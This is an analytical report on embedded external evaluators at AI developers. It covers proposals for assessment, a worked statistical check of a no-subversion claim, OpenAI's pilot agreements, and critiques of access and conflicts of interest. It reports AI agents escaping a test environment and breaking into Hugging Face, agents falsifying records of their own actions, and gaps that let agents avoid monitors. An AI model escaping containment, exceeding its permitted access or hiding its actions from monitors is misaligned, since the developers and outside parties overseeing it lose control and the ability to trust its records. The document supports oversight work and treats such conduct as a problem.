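| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, or alignment (whether models behave as intended) | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff or documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
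| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
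| Who deals with serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A named senior employee, then the oversight body, and eventually the government if others fail to act |

One argument for continuous assessment is that it shortens the time before evaluators can start looking for a new problem. Suppose evaluators visit for three weeks a year and a gap in the monitoring opens on a random day. On average, it will stay open for about 23 weeks before they return. With a three-week visit every quarter, the average falls to about four weeks. Permanent on-site evaluators could start looking immediately, although they might still miss the gap.

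Continuous assessment takes a lot of time and money, however. When METR and Redwood Research investigated one incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI tools they used to analyse the records cost about $400,000. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so evaluators who move into developers' offices may have to give up other testing.

Under GovAI's proposal, each quarterly report would give the evaluators' findings, evidence and uncertainties, along with any earlier recommendations the developer hasn't carried out. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals mattered. The developer would then publish its own response.

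Charnock and colleagues undermine this when they also suggest reassuring nervous developers with a contract that lets them withdraw before the findings are published. A developer could then leave whenever a report looked bad. If both sides announced every assessment at the start, readers would at least notice when a report never appeared.

### Checking a developer's claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute safety claims that the developer has made. Its concern is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

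1. Training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted to do so during internal use.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, someone would detect it.

Here is one way to check the third claim, with invented numbers.

1. **Define the claim.** The developer claims that its agents carried out a million tasks in March and never tried to disable or deceive the systems that monitor them.
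2. **Find the gaps.** The evaluators compare computing records with monitoring logs and discover that 20,000 of the tasks had no monitoring.
3. **Test the monitor.** They feed it 200 made-up examples of such attempts. It flags 160, or 80%.
4. **Read the flags.** The monitor flagged 400 of the 980,000 monitored tasks. The evaluators read them all and find no real attempt.
5. **Sample the rest.** They read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 unmonitored tasks and find no attempt there either.

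If there had been one attempt among the monitored tasks, the monitor would have had a 20% chance of missing it. The chance of missing two would be 0.2², or 4%, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that there was at most one. But by the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the unmonitored tasks, or 60 tasks, could contain an attempt. Most of the remaining doubt therefore comes from the 2% of tasks that nobody monitored, and the developer should start monitoring them.

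These figures assume that real attempts are as easy to detect as the made-up ones. A capable model might hide its attempts better. If the monitor caught only 20% of them, there would be a 5.5% chance (0.8^13) that it had missed 13 in a row. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that the model never makes them, but the evaluators couldn't prove that claim. They could report that they had found no attempt and explain how far their search went.

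An evaluator who could only query the finished model couldn't carry out the last four steps. The method also produces a definite result, which makes it harder for a developer to answer criticism with general statements about its commitment to safety. However, evaluators check only what the developer is willing to claim, whereas GovAI's proposal gives them more freedom to look for unexpected problems. An assessment could combine the two approaches, and Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point.

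### What developers promised and what has begun

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This promise is weaker because an external auditor need not have an employee's access.

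Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and on the terms the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

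| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and possibly OpenAI's monitoring | Scope of the monitoring assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing public about models used only internally |
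| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI and Transluce also plan to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Apollo will get relevant code, training data, training records and earlier versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It can also stop Apollo from publishing some of the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo may then explain how the omission affects its findings. If an employee tells Apollo something important,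 Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms fall short of employee-like access. Thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that they are short, that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the pilots includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. A first pilot can reasonably be narrow, since both sides must learn how to handle confidential material. The next round should show whether OpenAI intends to widen access.

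Apollo hasn't given a start date for its pilot, and the findings published so far come mainly from earlier exercises. In one, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

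OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. Apollo's right to explain omissions is a clear improvement.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

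Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped ran on an unreleased model and on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, neither of which was available to the public. The unreleased model was still in development, so nobody could have tested its final version, and a test of the public version of Sol would have covered a model with its safeguards on.

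Tests of finished models can still give warning about later ones. AISI's simulations showed that GPT-6 Astra would sometimes attack outside targets, and a developer could use a result like that to tighten controls before testing Astra's successor. Evaluators can also test earlier versions without being embedded in the developer, as METR has done with some internal models. Apollo's argument therefore supports earlier testing, but it does not by itself show that evaluators must be embedded.

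The model was only part of the problem. Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, weren't running on the cybersecurity tests involved. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored. An outside evaluator could not have discovered the gap, but one working inside OpenAI could have asked for a list of tests and checked which ones had monitoring.

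Many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that embedded observers could have prevented the incident, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. For that to happen, three things would have had to go right:

- The evaluators' agreement would have had to cover cybersecurity tests. Apollo's current pilot is limited to agreed questions, and METR's first assessment will cover one training run.
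- They would have had to notice the gap in time. METR's success at Anthropic makes this plausible. However, METR examined only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic later disclosed that misconfigured test machines had let its own models break into three organisations.
- OpenAI would have had to act on the warning before the test ran.

If each of these had a 70% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.7³, or 34%. The 70% is a guess, but a rescue that depends on several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely.

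The last step may have been the weakest. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, OpenAI had already received repeated warnings that such incidents were coming. If so, another warning from evaluators might have changed nothing unless they could take it to the board or publish it. But the fix might have been simple. When OpenAI replayed the incident, its new monitoring caught the escape well before the break-in. If evaluators had persuaded OpenAI to build that monitoring earlier and use it on the tests, they might well have stopped the break-in.

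Embedded evaluators would therefore have had a realistic chance of catching the problem, while testers of the final version had essentially none. Apollo Research, which says it intends to carry out such assessments and is preparing one at OpenAI, has an interest in this conclusion. It excludes staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer, but the organisation itself still has an interest in getting more of this work. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring is real regardless. Apollo's interest matters more for judging the claim that embedding is necessary, because cheaper arrangements would bring it less work.

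### When access produces little evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a serious objection in its title. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's office without collecting enough evidence to support a conclusion, or can collect enough but be unable to show it to anyone else.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident illustrates the first problem. METR and Redwood worked on site but couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions. With about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze, the investigators had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

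Better access lets evaluators test the right systems, but it doesn't make their methods more accurate. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the GovAI paper, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively.

Readers can judge an assessment from a report that covers what the evaluators asked for, what they received, what they tested and how often they missed planted faults. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that evaluators "had full access and raised no major concerns", because the evaluators may not have looked in the right place.

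### Who the evaluators depend on

Evaluators need the developer's permission to do their work, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

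Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic pays Accenture for the assessment, and the two companies also run a joint business that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. A report that damaged Anthropic could cost Accenture sales. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the assessment didn't address the conflict.

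Banning every tie between evaluators and developers would leave almost nobody to do the work. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths before. It would be more practical to forbid the largest conflicts, require evaluators to disclose the rest and have a second organisation repeat some of the checks. It would also help if evaluators kept their funding after publishing unwelcome findings.

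The commitments are also voluntary, so a developer can narrow the scope or end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer who invites evaluators in risks embarrassment and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing. The most careless developers may therefore be the last to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal mandate would change the balance of power. Some legal duties are appearing, such as a yearly outside audit of large developers' compliance under Illinois' SB 315, but such an audit doesn't necessarily place anyone inside the company.

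### What it means for a particular use

The benefits agency would learn little about its chatbot from even an excellent embedded assessment. Apollo might confirm that the supplier's model never tried to subvert its developers, but the chatbot could still give last year's income limits. GovAI's proposal deliberately concentrates on developers' own use of AI. The agency can use the reports to choose a supplier that handles warnings well and avoid one that hides its problems, but it still has to measure wrongful refusals itself.

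The agency could also apply the same idea to its own work. An adviser from a claimants' charity could spend two weeks there, with access to the logs, the grading instructions and the caseworkers who check refusals. The agency would ask the adviser to try to refute its claim that no more than three eligible families a month receive a wrongful refusal. Because the adviser spends every day with people who never applied, they might well start with the vague, discouraging answers that the software doesn't classify as refusals.
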